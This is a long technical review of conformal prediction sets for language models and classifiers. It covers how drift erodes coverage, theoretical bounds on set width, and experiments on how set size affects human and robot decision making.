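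Calibration on unrelated contexts does not fully explain the excess. If the calibration and test cases in a group are exchangeable, the group's threshold gives about 90% coverage even when the texts have nothing in common. A mismatch between calibration and test cases, tied scores or an implementation detail may have raised the thresholds.

The nearest-neighbour sets were much smaller, but they missed the coverage target in all four translation tests, so some of the reduction in size comes from lower coverage. Ulmer and colleagues could not raise coverage further by changing τ without making the sets very large. Their method also has no exact guarantee, because its weights depend on the data, and the possible loss of coverage from drift is too hard to estimate.

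Even a quarter of the vocabulary is more than 20,000 tokens in these models. The average also combines two very different kinds of set. With the larger translation model, most sets were either very small or contained tens of thousands of tokens.

In separate experiments on the smaller translation model, the nearest-neighbour method reached 94.4% coverage on German–English with prediction sets containing 31% of the vocabulary. On Japanese–English, it reached only 74.5% coverage with sets containing 15%. Both results differ considerably from those in the table, probably because these experiments used a different τ, so the method is sensitive to its settings.

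The number of neighbours had a smaller effect on German–English. With ten neighbours, coverage was 99.2% and the sets held 39% of the vocabulary, compared with 93.9% and 31% for 500 neighbours. With only ten neighbours and α = 0.1, the threshold is nearly always either the highest of the ten scores or infinite.

### What happened when noise entered the model

Ulmer and colleagues then simulated drift by adding random noise inside the models. They added it to the last hidden state before the prediction for translation, and to the input representation for web text. The reference text stayed the same, so they could still check whether each set contained the correct next token.

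As the noise increased, the entropy-group method eventually returned the full vocabulary, with thresholds close to one. With ordinary nucleus sampling, set sizes hardly changed, and coverage fell on web text. The nearest-neighbour sets grew considerably on web text in response to the noise, and kept coverage close to the target without expanding to the full vocabulary.

The methods also differ in how set size relates to entropy. Ulmer and colleagues measured this relationship for the smaller translation model on German–English with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and −1 when one always falls as the other rises.

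| | No noise | Highest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 8.46 | 10.08 |
| Correlation for ordinary nucleus sampling | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Correlation for entropy groups | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Correlation for nearest neighbours | −0.14 | −0.45 |

The cumulative rule alone would produce a positive correlation, because a flatter distribution needs more tokens to reach the same threshold. The nearest-neighbour method can counteract this by lowering the threshold where the model gave the correct tokens good scores in similar contexts. Ulmer and colleagues regard the negative correlation as a strength, because the set size then reflects evidence from similar inputs as well as the model's uncertainty.

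Dividing the sets into 75 groups by size and checking coverage in each shows better than the correlation alone whether the sets were large in the right places. For the larger model on German–English, coverage in the worst group was 72% with nearest neighbours, 34% with entropy groups and 0% with ordinary nucleus sampling. The small nearest-neighbour sets were therefore more reliable than those of the other two methods, although coverage in the worst group was still well below 90%.

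These differences did not show up in the quality of the generated text. On German–English, the larger model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 29.37 with all three methods. Ulmer and colleagues generated the translations at a temperature of 0.1, which puts most of the probability on the top few tokens, so thousands of unlikely tokens can enter the set without appearing in the translation.

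### Do larger models behave the same way?

Nobody appears to have published a replication of this comparison on larger or newer language models. The existing results do not show a consistent benefit from model size. In both translation tests, the larger M2M100 model had wider nearest-neighbour sets than the smaller one, but it also had higher coverage. Ravfogel and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters and found slightly worse calibration in larger models, but they did not report set sizes, so their result cannot show whether larger models produce smaller sets.

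The shape of the model's distribution may matter more than its size. Gemma-2B's average set under the cumulative score was a third of one percent of its vocabulary, compared with 94% or more for the entropy groups on M2M100. The tasks and methods differ, but M2M100's predictions were also unusually flat. If Ulmer and colleagues used natural logarithms, its average entropy of 8.46 is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about 4,700 tokens. Before applying a token-level method to a newer model, an operator can measure, without labels, how much probability lies outside the 100 and 1,000 most likely tokens.

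## How much width does a guarantee against drift require?

A prediction set can contain several thousand tokens because the prompt has many correct continuations, because the model or the nonconformity score ranks them badly, or because the operator has added a margin against drift. The necessary margin depends on what the operator assumes about the drift, and with no assumptions it includes most of the vocabulary.

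### Real uncertainty, poor ranking and protective width

Real uncertainty about the next token sets a minimum size for the prediction set. Suppose the earlier five-token example gave the true frequencies of the next token. A, B and C would together be correct 87% of the time, so even a perfect model would need all four tokens from A to D to cover 90% of the continuations of this prompt.

A poor ranking adds to that minimum. If the frequencies stay the same but the model ranks 35 wrong tokens above D, a set of top-ranked tokens must contain 39 tokens to include D.

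A simulation in *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect for numerical predictions. When the scores are computed with the correct regression coefficients, the ideal 95% interval has a width of 3.92. With the least accurate coefficients tested, the variance of the errors triples, so the interval must widen to about 6.8 even without drift, although the outcomes are no more random than before.

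A large set may mean that the model is truly uncertain or that the conformal method is inefficient on the data, as Srinivas (2025) points out in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*. An operator can't tell which from set size alone, but can learn more by running two scores on the same prompts and comparing set sizes at equal coverage, since any difference must come from the scores. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses this comparison to judge a new score for language models.

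The true frequencies also limit how small the sets can be under any method. Correia and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, treat a prediction set as a list of guesses and apply Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information. Rearranged and slightly simplified, their bound is

average of log(set size) ≥ H − h(e) − e log M

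Here H is the average entropy of the correct output given the prompt, e is the miss rate, M is the number of possible outputs, and h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e). Suppose every prompt has 148 equally likely correct tokens out of 256,000, so that H is about 5.0. With a miss rate of 10%, the average log set size must be at least 3.4, which corresponds to about 31 tokens. The smallest set that reaches 90% coverage has 134 tokens, so the bound is valid but loose.

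The inequality also holds after drift, with the entropy and miss rate of the new data, and recalibration cannot avoid it. It is of limited practical use because H is the entropy of the true frequencies. The entropy of the model's own predictions cannot replace it, since those predictions may be wrong.

### The margin for a shift of known size

Protective width is the easiest of the three to calculate. Let F₀(q) again be the share of correct outputs that score at or below the threshold q at calibration. Suppose the operator assumes that drift moves the distribution by a total variation distance of at most ε, so that no event's probability changes by more than ε. "The set contains the correct output" is one such event, which gives

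coverage after the drift ≥ F₀(q) − ε

To keep coverage at 1 − α, the set must therefore satisfy F₀(q) ≥ 1 − α + ε before the drift.

A smaller margin would not be enough, because an adversary could take a share ε of the cases in which the correct output barely enters the set and replace that output with one just outside it. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) prove that this construction attains the limit. Protecting against ε therefore means running ordinary conformal prediction with an error rate of α − ε.

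The table applies this at α = 0.1. Its last column gives the usual minimum number of calibration cases. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that this minimum also applies to guarantees against drift.

| Largest shift ε | Coverage needed before the drift | Calibration cases needed for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
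| 0.02 | 92% | 12 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.08 | 98% | 49 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.10 or more | 100% | No number is enough |

Once ε exceeds α, every set must include every token, however good the model is. If the set for even one prompt leaves out a token, the adversary can move more than 10% of the probability to that prompt with that token as the correct output.

How much larger the prediction set must be to guard against a smaller shift depends on the tail of the model's distribution. If Gemma-2B's average probabilities matched the true frequencies, raising coverage from 85% to 96% would multiply the set size by ten.

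### A cheaper guarantee from a stricter measure of drift

Drift within a total variation limit can produce outputs that were impossible at calibration. Cauchois and colleagues rule this out by measuring drift with an f-divergence, the average of a penalty f applied to the density ratio between the new and old distributions. They require f to grow faster than the ratio itself, whereas total variation's penalty grows only in proportion to it. Their requirement also means that making a rare event common uses up much of the allowed drift.

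For a chi-square penalty, f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the worst case has a simple formula. If a set covers a share β of cases before the drift and the divergence is at most ρ, coverage afterwards is at least

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

To guarantee 90% coverage after drift, coverage before drift must be 93.5% for a divergence ρ of 0.01, 96.1% for 0.05, and 99.5% for 1. The required level approaches 100% as ρ grows but never reaches it, so the threshold stays finite if there are enough calibration cases (about 218 at ρ = 1). A finite threshold can still admit most of a vocabulary, as the long tail of Gemma-2B shows.

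The saving in width depends entirely on the assumption. If users start sending prompts of a kind that could not have appeared in the calibration data, and the correct outputs score outside the old range, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee no longer ensures any coverage.

The operator also has to choose ρ before seeing the drift. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating it from the calibration data, because future data may shift towards the hard cases already present there. They look for sizeable subgroups of inputs with unusually high scores, then pick a ρ large enough to keep coverage at the target within them. They describe the method as heuristic and call how to choose the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question.

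### Full coverage of every drift, with no information

A guarantee can hold under any drift and still be useless. One example is the mix of full and empty sets described earlier, if a random draw picks the full set with 90% probability each time. This rule has 90% coverage for every prompt, and therefore under every distribution. It is a special case of a more general construction in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Srinivas mentions a variant that returns a random subset of the possible outputs. Both rules return 90% of the vocabulary on average.

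Randomisation changes the total variation result slightly, because a random set need not be full every time. Let p be the lowest probability with which any token enters the set for any prompt. An adversary who can move a share ε of the probability will move it to that prompt and make that token correct. Coverage is then at most (1 − ε) + εp, so a target of 1 − α requires

p ≥ 1 − α/ε

With an allowed miss rate of α = 0.1 and drift of up to ε = 0.2, the prediction set for any input must include each token with probability at least 1/2, so the average set holds at least half the vocabulary. If nothing limits the drift, ε is 1 and the average set holds at least 90% of the vocabulary. The random rule, which includes each token with probability 0.9, achieves this minimum, so no method can guarantee coverage with smaller sets on average without assumptions about the drift.

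### What coverage at every prompt would cost

Users would prefer a guarantee for their own prompt. If coverage were 90% at every prompt, overall coverage would also remain 90% when the mix of prompts changed, as long as the correct answers stayed the same.

The obstacle is a result from Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, who adapted a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. It has three conditions:

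- The calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from one unknown distribution.
- The method covers at least 1 − α of cases at almost every input, for every possible distribution.
- The input in question has a probability of zero on its own, as an exact temperature reading does.

Under these conditions, the prediction set includes each possible label with probability at least 1 − α, so on average it contains at least a fraction 1 − α of all labels. When the output is a number instead of a label, the set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.

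Text prompts do not meet the third condition, because a prompt is a finite string of characters and each prompt that users send has some positive probability. Vovk stresses that the condition is essential, because for a frequent input a method can calibrate on earlier cases with the same input. At α = 0.1, this takes at least nine labelled copies of the prompt. That is realistic for a service with a fixed set of questions, but a long prompt typed by a user will rarely have appeared before.

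A close version of the result still applies to such rare prompts. Suppose a prompt has probability p, there are n calibration cases, and we change the prompt's correct output to an arbitrary token y while leaving everything else the same. The change can affect the calibration data only if they include the prompt, which happens with probability at most np. A method with guaranteed coverage at this prompt must include y in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − α after the change, so it must include y with probability at least 1 − α − np before the change.

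For a one-in-a-million prompt and 1,000 calibration cases, the set must include each token in the vocabulary with probability at least 0.899. The average set then holds about 230,000 of 256,000 tokens, almost as many as under the random rule. The theorem does not strictly apply to text prompts, but this exemption helps only with common ones.

*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds a similar boundary for a related problem, constructing intervals for the average outcome at each input. When the effective number of possible inputs is far above the square of the sample size, discrete inputs behave like continuous ones because the data rarely contain the same input twice. Below that number, narrow intervals are sometimes possible even when most inputs are missing from the data. This result is about averages, so it does not guarantee small prediction sets for unseen prompts.

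A weaker guarantee would apply within every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases. Lowering the overall error rate to αδ achieves this, because even if all the misses fall in one group of size δ, the error rate there is only α. With α = 0.1, this means 99% coverage overall for δ = 0.1 and 99.9% for δ = 0.01. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* proves that, for numerical outputs, no method with this guarantee can have essentially shorter intervals on average.

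Even average coverage can require sets this wide when the labelled cases differ from the cases of interest. *Conditional Predictive Inference for Missing Outcomes* (2024) considers prediction sets for cases whose outcomes are missing. If no input value has positive probability and the user assumes nothing further, the set must include any given output with a probability of roughly 1 − α or more. The paper notes similar results for covariate shift, which is why reweighting methods need a known or well-estimated density ratio.

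### Limits on coverage and size over a stream

Online methods such as adaptive conformal inference (ACI) give a weaker guarantee, which is that coverage will be right on average over time. Srinivas studies how small the sets can be under this guarantee. In her setting, the method outputs an interval between 0 and 1 each day before it receives that day's value. She compares the average width of these intervals with the width of the narrowest fixed interval, chosen in hindsight, that misses at most a share α of the values.

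One of her examples shows the difficulty. The target is 50% coverage, and in the first half of the stream every value lies between 0 and 0.01. In the second half, the values either spread over the whole range or shrink to between 0 and 0.0001. The two streams look identical until halfway, but they call for different choices:

- If the values later shrink, the best fixed interval skips the first half and has a width of 0.0001. A method that covered the first half has already spent an average width of 0.005 over the stream, 50 times as much.
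- If the values later spread out, the best fixed interval covers the first half and has a width of 0.01. A method that waited and covered the second half has an average width of 0.5, also 50 times as much.

No update rule can avoid this dilemma, because the information needed to choose arrives too late.

Her general result sets a price for accepting more misses in exchange for smaller sets. Let μ be the largest factor by which the method's intervals may exceed the best fixed interval, and let w be the smallest width worth distinguishing. On the worst stream, the number of misses must then be at least on the order of

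[log(1/w) / log μ] × αT

where T is the number of days and the total cannot exceed T. If w is one thousandth of the range, allowing intervals ten times the best width gives a factor of 3 in front of αT, apart from a constant that the theorem leaves open. Srinivas also gives an algorithm that matches the bound up to constants when μ is above 3.

Any method whose coverage tends to 1 − α on every stream must therefore sometimes return sets far wider than necessary. ACI's cycle of full sets is an extreme case, but a better update rule could not eliminate the excess width on every stream. The proof covers numerical intervals, and nobody appears to have published the same bound for sets of tokens.

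This penalty does not apply to exchangeable data. With a different setting, the same algorithm produces intervals no wider than the best fixed interval (or w, if that is larger), and its coverage falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the stream grows. But the operator has to choose the setting in advance. Srinivas proves that if a method limits interval width on every possible stream, its number of misses must exceed αT by a multiplicative factor, even on some streams with no drift.

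### Worst cases and known structure

All these limits describe the worst drift that the assumptions allow, and real drift is usually less harmful. A measured loss of coverage is a lower bound on the total variation distance, so we can compare the set size required in theory with the size needed in practice. When Doula and Mühlhäuser changed the serving settings on MMLU-Pro, coverage fell by about 26 percentage points. The distance was therefore at least 0.26 on average, and sets guaranteed against every shift of that size would contain all ten options. Their largest-threshold remedy, which relies on knowing the twelve possible configurations, needed an average of only 7.5 options.

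Results for image classifiers are similar. Cauchois and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 model on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set that imitates the original ImageNet. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 80% of cases against a target of 90%, so protection based on total variation would again have required full sets. Their chi-square method raised coverage with sets they describe as not substantially larger, though they show the sizes only in a chart.

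In their tests on nine regression datasets, they set the allowed divergence to 0.01. On five of the datasets, average coverage still exceeded the 95% target, although the actual divergences ranged from 0.02 to 3.65. Coverage held because the drift did not concentrate on the cases with the highest scores. The guarantee did not ensure this, and on some of the other datasets a limit of 0.01 was not enough.

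Knowing how the data will shift lowers the price further. In the earlier example, law questions rise from 10% of prompts to 50%, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance is 0.4 and the chi-square divergence is 0.89. At α = 0.1, the margin depends on how much of this the operator knows:

| What the operator knows | Coverage needed before the drift |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance is at most 0.4 | Full sets |
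| Chi-square divergence is at most 0.89 | 99.5% |
| Law questions will rise to 50%, and all of them score higher than the rest | 98% |
| Law questions will rise to 50%, and their scores resemble the rest | 90% |

The operator could also calibrate law questions separately, so that users with general questions keep their smaller sets. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists such guarantees for chosen groups or labels among the feasible substitutes for coverage at every prompt. It also lists the requirement that coverage errors average to zero when weighted by a function of the input. If that function is the density ratio of a particular drift, and the answers to each prompt stay the same, coverage under that drift is exactly 1 − α. An operator can therefore prepare for a few plausible drifts without making the sets large enough for every conceivable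 one.

The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) describes local validity, a related compromise by Lei and Wasserman between average coverage and coverage at every input. For prompts, this would mean coverage within each region of similar prompts, and the extra width needed would depend on how finely the operator divided the prompts into regions.

Drift may also change every score slightly, rather than a few scores by a lot. Aolaritei and colleagues show that if no score rises by more than a fixed amount, adding that amount to the threshold preserves coverage, and the required level stays at 1 − α. Their score is the negative logarithm of the probability, so their largest allowance, 2, lowers the probability cut-off by a factor of about 7. With the cumulative score, which cannot exceed one, the same approach can admit the whole vocabulary. Gemma-2B's threshold was 0.9847, so an allowance of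 only 0.016 would be enough to do this.

They tested both kinds of shift together on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs whose test images came from cameras in new locations. With well-chosen allowances, sets of about 7 of the 182 classes gave 90% coverage. However, they found those allowances by measuring coverage on the shifted photographs, which requires labels from after the drift. They leave estimating the allowances automatically to future work.

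## What does a wide set cost the people and systems that use it?

When an operator widens prediction sets to restore coverage, whoever acts on those sets has more candidates to handle. The added work depends on which cases get larger sets and on what the user does with a set that holds more than one answer.

### Measuring informativeness

Most papers report the mean set size. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives the mean set size and coverage for three 70-billion-parameter models on clinical questions in each medical specialty, and treats a lower mean as more informative. But two methods with the same mean can differ a lot in usefulness.

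Suppose two methods answer the same 100 questions, each with five options. Method A always returns two options. Method B returns one option for 75 questions and all five for the other 25.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Mean size | 2 | 2 |
| Median size | 2 | 1 |
| Single-answer sets | 0% | 75% |
| Full sets | 0% | 25% |
| Coverage by set size | 90% for two options | 87% for one option, 100% for five |
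| Correct answers by a random guesser | 45 | 70 |
| Correct answers by an expert verifier | 90 | 90 |

The two users in the last rows come from *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), which simulates how people might use a set. The random guesser picks a member of the set at random, so every extra candidate lowers the chance of success. The expert verifier recognises the correct answer whenever the set contains it, so it does worse only when coverage falls. Most real users probably fall between the two.

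The share of single-answer sets shows how often a user can act without choosing between options, but a low coverage target can raise that share. In *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, most models' sets shrank to one option at α = 0.4, a coverage target of only 60%.

Method B also exceeds the 10% error rate the user asked for when it gives a single answer. Those answers are wrong 13% of the time, which its overall coverage doesn't show.

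### Coverage within groups of equal size

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, propose a way to check whether coverage varies with set size. If coverage were 90% for every input, it would also be 90% among sets of any given size. They therefore group test cases by set size, compute coverage in each group and report the largest deviation from the target, which they call the size-stratified coverage violation.

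RAPS is a version of the cumulative score that adds a penalty for each candidate below a chosen rank. The table shows its coverage by set size on 20,000 ImageNet photographs with 1,000 possible labels, for three penalty strengths, all with overall coverage of 90%.

| Set size | No penalty | Penalty of 0.001 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 88% | 88% | 93% |
| 2–3 | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| 4–6 | 91% | 91% | 83% |
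| 7–10 | 93% | 93% | No sets |
| 11–100 | 94% | 93% | No sets |
| 101–1,000 | 97% | 90% | No sets |

Without a penalty, the largest sets were wider than necessary and the smallest missed the correct label too often. The strongest penalty limited sets to five labels, and coverage of the hardest images fell to 83%. With a light penalty, coverage stayed within three percentage points of 90% in every group.

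A method that always returns the same number of candidates, such as Method A, gets a perfect score on this measure because it has only one group, even though its sets don't show which cases are hard. Coverage estimates for small groups are also unreliable. With a penalty of 0.1, coverage among sets of 11 to 100 labels was 59%, but there were only 22 such sets.

### A trial with two text tasks

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each person did one of three tasks with no help, with the model's top three answers, or with a conformal set. There were 50 people for each combination of task and type of help. One task was to label the emotion in a Reddit comment, and another was to label the type of a named entity in a Wikipedia sentence, each with ten options. The third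 was to identify an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, with 20 options.

The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to have the same coverage as the top-three lists, so the comparison would isolate the effect of varying the set size.

| Task | Coverage, top three | Coverage, conformal | Mean conformal size | Effect on accuracy (Cohen's d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
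| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Named entities | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 0.0008 |

Cohen's d is the difference in mean accuracy between the conformal and top-three groups, divided by the standard deviation. People were more accurate with conformal sets on all three tasks, even though these sets contained the correct answer slightly less often. The conformal sets were smaller on average and also varied in size, and the main trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Response times showed no consistent pattern.

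A follow-up on the emotion task changed only the size of the conformal sets. Fifty new participants received sets from a less optimised procedure, which averaged 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. Their accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the smaller sets and 55.4% for the top-three lists. The standard errors were 1.2 to 1.3 points, so the 2.2-point drop could be due to chance. At any given set size, accuracy was similar in both groups. The wider procedure did worse mainly because it produced fewer single-answer sets, on which people were most accurate.

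Two features of the trial limit how far its results apply to language models. Its text models were small classifiers from the RoBERTa family, which choose from a fixed list of labels and do not generate text. Participants also saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. The share of their answers that came from the conformal set roughly matched the stated coverage rate. If drift lowered the true rate and nobody corrected the stated rate, users who trusted the stated rate would rely on the sets too much.

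People given prediction sets were sometimes less accurate than the model alone. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was correct 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people given the smaller conformal sets.

### Large sets on distorted images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested much wider sets and included drift. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of the photographs had severe artificial blur, snow or frost. Participants saw either no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a RAPS set with a 95% target. They could always search for labels that weren't displayed.

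The table gives estimated accuracy. A dash marks results that appear only in a chart.

| Images | Mean set size | No predictions | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Undistorted, hard, larger sets | 51.5 | – | – | – | 52.8% |
| Distorted, easy | 5.0 or 28.1 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
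| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The fall from 74.2% to 52.8% in the first two rows does not isolate the effect of set size, because the larger sets belonged to different images. Comparing displays within a row is safer. On easy distorted images, the top-ten list and the conformal set both always contained the correct label, yet people did six points worse with the conformal set. Zhang and colleagues suspect that longer lists take more mental effort. People may also have done better with the top-ten list because only that display showed the model's confidence in each label.

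On the hard distorted images, the sets contained the correct label 90% of the time, but people found it only about half the time. The sets held around 91 labels, and people using them did no better than people with no predictions. For the same images, the top ten labels included the correct one only 20% of the time, and people who saw that list were 22 points less accurate than people without help. A narrow set that has lost its coverage can therefore do more harm than a wide one that has kept it.

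The 80 test images were a selected sample. Coverage on distorted images tended to be around 80% in other samples. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether large sets still help when coverage drops.

Neither experiment gave people a set of answers from a generative language model, and the closest recent studies tested other things. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how far people rely on a model's confident wording. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent restricted the moves available to players of a wildfire game. Among the 1,600 participants, those with restricted choices scored about 30% higher than those who played without help. This supports narrowing options in general, but the study tested game moves rather than a language model's answers.

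### Checking an answer or choosing one

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain why a wide set causes more difficulty for some users than for others. Some people form their own judgement first and use the set to check it. Others start from the set and choose among its members, which is difficult because the set alone does not show which member is most credible.

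A wider set is more likely to include a wrong first guess, so someone using the set to check an answer is more likely to leave the mistake uncorrected. A set that contains every possible answer can't reveal any mistakes. A wider set also gives someone choosing from it more candidates to rule out.

A third type of user picks the action whose worst outcome, across all the possibilities in the set, is least bad. A doctor following this rule might refer a patient to a specialist because the set includes one rare but deadly disease. If drift correction adds that disease to every patient's set, the doctor refers every patient.

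A system can also forbid answers outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,751 people in which this restriction led to better performance than letting people answer freely. The restriction can also do harm when the set omits the correct label, because someone who would have been right alone then has to answer wrongly. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports a trade-off between raising average accuracy and avoiding this harm. Wider sets reduce the risk because they omit the correct label less often, but they also narrow the choice less.

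### A robot that asks for help

In automated systems, the cost of width can be easier to count. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo, a planner that uses a language model to choose a robot's next action:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible actions. The planner adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
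2. The model gives a probability to each option letter.
3. The planner applies the simple probability score, with a threshold from 400 calibration scenarios, to form a prediction set.
4. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. If it has more, the robot asks a person to choose.

The person picks the correct action if it is in the set and otherwise stops the robot. The coverage guarantee then applies to the rate of correctly completed tasks, as long as new scenarios come from the calibration distribution, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

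The main comparison method, Simple Set, adds up the model's raw probabilities until they reach a chosen total, without calibration. Ren and colleagues adjusted that total so that both methods planned correctly about equally often in simulation. The table shows their results for a robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. They ran the last two models without the physical robot.

| Method and model | Correct plans | Mean set size | Requests for help |
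|---|---|---|---|
| No help, PaLM-2L | 62% | – | 0% |
| Simple Set, PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| KnowNo, instruction-tuned PaLM-2L | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain option letters, and calibration made up for this with wider sets. A robot using it still met its target, but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. These are 2023 models, so the rates are out of date, but a newer model that ranked the options poorly would have the same problem.

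For this robot, the share of single-answer sets is a more useful measure than mean set size, because the robot has to interrupt a person even when a set contains only two actions. Instruction tuning reduced PaLM-2L's mean set size from 2.22 to 1.86, but the robot asked for help just as often, because tuning mostly removed sets of three or four options.

Requests for help also add up over a task. In a second test, a robot arm sorted three food items and needed help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. If each of the three steps independently had a 0.58 probability of needing help, at least one would need it in 1 − 0.42³, or 93%, of trials.

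Ren and colleagues did not test drift. If a correction for drift put all five options in every set, the robot would ask someone to choose among all five at every step. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the model to produce smaller sets lowered the rate of requests in a similar planning system.

### Is a wide set useful as a warning?

A wide set could still help if the user takes it as a reason to be careful. A doctor who sees five possible diagnoses may order another test. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people working without help were less accurate on cases where the model produced larger sets, so set size did indicate which cases were also hard for people. For language models, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues' finding that set size correlated strongly with accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

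A set's width can warn users that a question is hard only if hard questions get wider sets than easy ones. Suppose each question has six possible answers, and a model gives one option on 80 easy questions and four on 20 hard ones. A user who double-checks every set with more than one option checks 20 sets. If a correction for drift adds two options to every set, the easy questions have three and the hard ones six, so the same user checks all 100. The user can adapt by checking only sets with more than three options. But if the correction widens every set to six, set size no longer helps the user decide which ones to check.

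Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) can make set size a poor guide to how hard a prompt is, because past misses widen the sets for easy and hard prompts alike. Doula and Mühlhäuser's two-stage remedy had nearly the same problem for two models on MMLU-Pro, where the sets contained almost every answer option and their size could vary little.

A wide set can be at least as good a sign of a hard input after drift as before. In Zhang and colleagues' data, distortion raised the median set size for hard images from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, while for easy images it stayed at one or two. The threshold was fixed, so the sets grew because the model's predictions became less certain. However, Zhang and colleagues defined difficulty by the probability the model gave to the correct label, which also influences set size, so the link between difficulty and set size partly follows from that definition.

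With a fixed threshold, drift can also shrink the sets as coverage falls, so users lose the warning of a wide set when they need it most. This happened in Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests on MMLU-Pro. Width also may not follow the model's own uncertainty. In Ulmer and colleagues' nearest-neighbour sets, it was negatively correlated with entropy.

An operator can check whether a wide set still signals a difficult case by labelling some cases after the drift and comparing the accuracy of the model's top answer across set sizes. If accuracy is about the same for narrow and wide sets, width no longer identifies the difficult cases. When the set contains all 256,000 tokens, a short message that the model is unsure, or a refusal to answer, would be as informative to the user as the full list.

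## Which methods keep sets small, and what do they give up?

A system can avoid very large prediction sets by excluding most of the vocabulary in advance, declining difficult questions, deleting doubtful claims from a text, or fixing the set size and accepting whatever coverage results. Each method changes the coverage guarantee. All four depend on calibration data, so drift can still undermine them.

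### Removing tokens from the vocabulary

In their December 2025 preprint, Kotla and Kotla cut Gemma-2B's average prediction set from 847 tokens to 4.3, with 89.7% coverage on reading-comprehension questions. Their method has four steps:

1. Remove 1,847 control, reserved and unprintable tokens from the vocabulary of 256,000.
2. Run the model on 1,000 validation prompts and remove another 198,432 tokens that never received a probability above 0.00001. This leaves 55,721 tokens.
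3. Recompute the probabilities of the remaining tokens at a temperature of 0.1.
4. Calibrate the cumulative score on the new probabilities and build each set from the remaining tokens only.

The table separates the effect of the mask (the removal of tokens) from that of the temperature. The target was 90%.

| Version | Coverage | Mean set size | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 91.2% | 847 | 612 |
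| Mask only | 90.8% | 142 | 98 |
| Temperature of 0.1 only | 76.4% | 3.1 | 2 |
| Mask and temperature of 0.1 | 89.7% | 4.3 | 3 |

The mask made the sets six times smaller, and the lower temperature then made them another 33 times smaller. Temperature does not change how the model ranks tokens, so sets of about four tokens can reach 90% coverage only if the model already usually ranked the correct token near the top. The original sets were therefore large mainly because of the cumulative score. The simple probability score might have produced small sets without the mask, but Kotla and Kotla did not test it.

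Some of the reported results are hard to reconcile with the method. A freshly calibrated threshold should give about 90% coverage at any temperature, and with 3,000 calibration cases and 2,000 test cases, chance cannot explain a fall to 76.4%. Reusing a threshold from another temperature could explain it. Coverage was also only 91.3% when the model gave the correct token a probability above 0.5. Such a token always ranks first, so only an empty set can miss it, and about 9% of those sets would have to be empty.

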